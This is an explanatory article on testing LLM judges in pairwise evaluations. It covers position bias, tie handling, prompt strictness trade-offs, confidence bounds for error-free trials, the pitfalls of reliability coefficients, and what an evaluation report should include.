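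Passing either test does not guarantee passing the other. Two newer judges, Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b, later passed the 75% threshold on the same questions with both prompts, but gpt-oss-120b did not meet the first requirement. With the neutral prompt, it preferred one of two identical answers in 2 of 102 cases. That is only 2%, but the upper confidence bound of 6.0% was too high.

Usami and colleagues also required at least 99% of replies to be readable. Devstral Small 2 wrapped 211 of its 612 replies in formatting marks that the instructions did not allow, so the researchers reported no accuracy for it. A designer could change the program that reads the replies to accept these marks, but would then need to rerun the trial.

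### A pass that hid a weak subset

The researchers repeated the test on 485 unused questions with one judge, a compressed version of Qwen3.5-35B. The judge rated every identical pair a tie and passed both thresholds with both prompts. Its overall success rate was 86% with the neutral prompt and 80% with the strict one.

On the 77 questions about following precise instructions, however, the judge chose the preferred answer in only 91 of 154 verdicts (59%) with the neutral prompt and 58 of 154 (37.7%) with the strict one. Its combined success rate on the other five subsets was 88% with the strict prompt. Precise instructions made up only 16% of the questions, so the weak result lowered the overall success rate by only about eight percentage points, and the judge still passed. The overall pass would have misled someone who used this judge mainly to check whether answers obey detailed instructions.

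The 37.7% figure counts ties as failures, and the paper does not report ties and wrong choices separately for this subset, so the figure does not show that the judge did worse than guessing. Some of the benchmark's labels may also be wrong.

Pairs of computer programs can have more certain answers. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 sets of three short programs: a correct one, an equally correct one written differently, and a faulty one. They checked the programs on every allowed input. All three judges they tested rated every pair of correct programs a tie. Qwen3.8 chose the correct program over the faulty one at least 95% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b always did. The programs came from only eight simple templates, so these results may not carry over to longer code or to prose.

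### Building the gap in steps

A benchmark label shows which answer is better but not by how much. Usami and colleagues controlled the size of the gap by writing answers to ten tasks with five requirements each. A level-1 answer met the first requirement, a level-2 answer met the first two, and so on. For example, an invitation might need a date, a time, a place, a price and a contact. A version with the first four is one step better than a version with the first three. A step is one more requirement met, not a unit of Δ, because one omission may matter more than another.

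The researchers kept the lengths of the two answers within about 7% of each other, but in the five-step pairs the better answer was always four words shorter. A judge that always picked the shorter answer would have scored perfectly on those pairs. Designers who build their own pairs can avoid this by making the better answer longer in half of them.

The set also included 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. Usami and colleagues call a preference in these pairs stable if the judge picks the same answer in both orders, positional if it picks the same slot in both orders, and one-sided if it picks a winner in one order and answers "tie" in the other.

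A one-sided pair contains one false preference in two verdicts, so

false-preference rate = stable + positional + ½ × one-sided

where each term is a share of all pairs.

| Judge | Stable | Positional | One-sided | Tie in both orders | False-preference rate | Detects one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 0.992 | 1.00 |
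| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 0.258 | 0.94 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B have almost the same false-preference rate, but they need different remedies. Judging in both orders would turn nearly all of Llama's false preferences into ties. It would leave 27 of Qwen2.5-14B's in place, because that judge chose the same answer in both orders. Some of those 27 choices may be reasonable, since two answers that meet the same requirements can differ in clarity. Qwen2.5-32B's false preferences were mostly one-sided, which suggests the pairs lay close to its threshold for calling a tie.

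### What a stricter prompt costs

With a stricter prompt, Qwen2.5-32B's false-preference rate fell from 25.8% to 0%, but its detection rate for one-step differences also fell, from 94% to 50%. The model marked the pairs it missed as ties.

The judge may have become less sensitive to the difference, or it may have been equally sensitive but required a larger difference before naming a winner. A rough calculation supports the second explanation. Suppose the judge's estimate of the gap follows a bell curve, and it names a winner when the estimate passes a threshold in either direction. The neutral results fit a threshold of 1.13 standard deviations and a one-step gap of 2.69. Raising only the threshold, to 2.69, gives 50% detection and a false-preference rate of 0.7%. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one false preference in the 120 verdicts, so observing none is unsurprising. However,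 Usami and colleagues tested only two prompts, which is too few to rule out some loss of sensitivity.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* found the same trade-off with stronger judges and five levels of strictness. The researchers wanted judges to ignore decorative citations. They wrote 100 pairs in which both answers were correct, but the plain one gave complete reasoning and the one with citations skipped a step. Two human raters both preferred the plain answer in 91 of the pairs. The table shows how often each judge preferred the plain answer.

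| Judge | No warning | Mild warning | Ignore citation style | Correctness first | Tie if both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 99.5% | 97% | 43% | 52% |

The last column is not a fair test of ability, because its prompt required judges to ignore differences in reasoning when both answers were correct. The fourth prompt is a better test because it allowed judges to separate two correct answers by the completeness of their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still called a tie in more than a quarter of its verdicts under that prompt.

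The mild warning was enough on another set, where the plain answer was only slightly more specific and humans mostly saw a tie. Without a warning, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 50.5% of verdicts on that set. With the mild warning, none of the three commercial judges ever chose it. A designer should therefore try several strengths of instruction on both equal and unequal pairs, and use the mildest one that removes the bias. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends testing the chosen version again on pairs that weren't used to choose it, since the best of several prompts may have done well partly by luck.

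### How many trial pairs are enough

A judge that makes no errors in a trial may still have a real error rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without an error | Upper 95% bound | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
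| 102 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

So the 0 errors that Usami and colleagues observed in 102 trials are compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.9%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the approximation to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

To show that the rate is below 5%, a designer needs 59 trials without an error, 93 with one error or 124 with two. With the same two false preferences, gpt-oss-120b would therefore have met this standard in a slightly larger trial.

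The trials must be different pairs, not repeats of one pair, and the bound applies only to pairs like those in the trial.

Small trials are just as uninformative about success rates. A judge that picks the better answer in 26 of 30 pairs has a success rate of 87%, but its lower 95% bound is 72%, so it would miss the 75% threshold that Qwen2.5-32B passed with 82% on 102 questions.

### Why reliability coefficients can mislead

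*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a reliability coefficient calculated from a judge's ordinary verdicts may reflect the answers being judged more than the judge. A designer might use such a coefficient instead of building a trial because it requires no known answers.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims it might contain. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each claim was present. Zhu had chosen which claims to include, so the right verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, the judge was wrong 4.7% of the time.

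The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, measures how consistently the items of a test separate strong from weak respondents. Here the items are the checklist claims and the respondents are the answers. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. Since a perfect judge would also have scored about 0.52, this value does not show that the judge was unreliable.

KR-20 depends on how much the answers differ. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, it averaged 0.01 when all answers had the same chance of including each claim, and 0.68 when that chance ranged from 10% to 90%. It was about the same for a judge with a 20% error rate on widely spread answers (0.457) as for a judge with a 10% error rate on a narrower set (0.451).

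Reliability coefficients for pairwise scales behave the same way. Reliability is the variance of the true strengths divided by that variance plus the error variance. Suppose a judge's verdicts estimate each option's strength with a standard error of 0.5. If the true strengths have a standard deviation of 1, reliability is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80. If the options are closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.5, reliability is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.50, even though the estimates are equally precise. Zhu therefore argues that a value under 0.7 does not by itself show that a model is unfit to judge.

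Two other statistics, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, can be mistaken for measures of how often the judge is right. With a pass mark of five claims, the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were right for 92.8% of the answers. Its dependability index, which compares squared distances from the pass mark, was 0.60. Its Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates whether an answer would pass again with a different sample of claims, was 0.81. The correct verdicts themselves scored only 0.54 and 0.78 on these measures.

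Exact repeats can mislead in the opposite direction. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, the judge gave the same scores both times, so its reliability across repeats was a perfect 1.000, regardless of its accuracy. Zhu suggests rewording the instructions instead of repeating them, since an evaluation normally uses one wording, which affects its results. Three wordings give only a rough estimate.

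*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) has the judge compare each pair four times, using two differently worded prompts in both orders. If the votes split two against two, the pattern shows whether the choice changed with position, with the prompt, or with both.

Zhu's remedy is to calculate any coefficient on the correct verdicts as well, and to report error rates by type. The judge wrongly accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and wrongly rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines in the scored questions accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so a designer would know which lines to rewrite.

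### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge how far to trust a pairwise evaluation, with results from the trial and the main run kept separate:

- Position consistency for each size of quality gap, with the number of pairs and the source of the gaps. A single average depends on the mix of easy and close pairs.
- The direction of position bias, given as the shares of pairs on which the judge chose the first position twice and the second position twice. The difference between them can be zero even when both are large.
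- The position-lock share, if the judge answered each pair repeatedly, next to the share expected by chance. Without it, a fixed answer letter can pass for neutrality.
- The tie rate, separately for identical, nearly equal and clearly unequal pairs. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* also asks for accuracy with ties included, accuracy on decided pairs alone, and the share of pairs decided.
- The full judge configuration: the exact model version, prompt, judging instructions, sampling settings, serving software and the program that reads the verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* adds the share of replies that the program could read and what it did with the rest. In that study's own debate experiment, the software recorded an unreadable first verdict as "A" and kept no log of how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from the judges.
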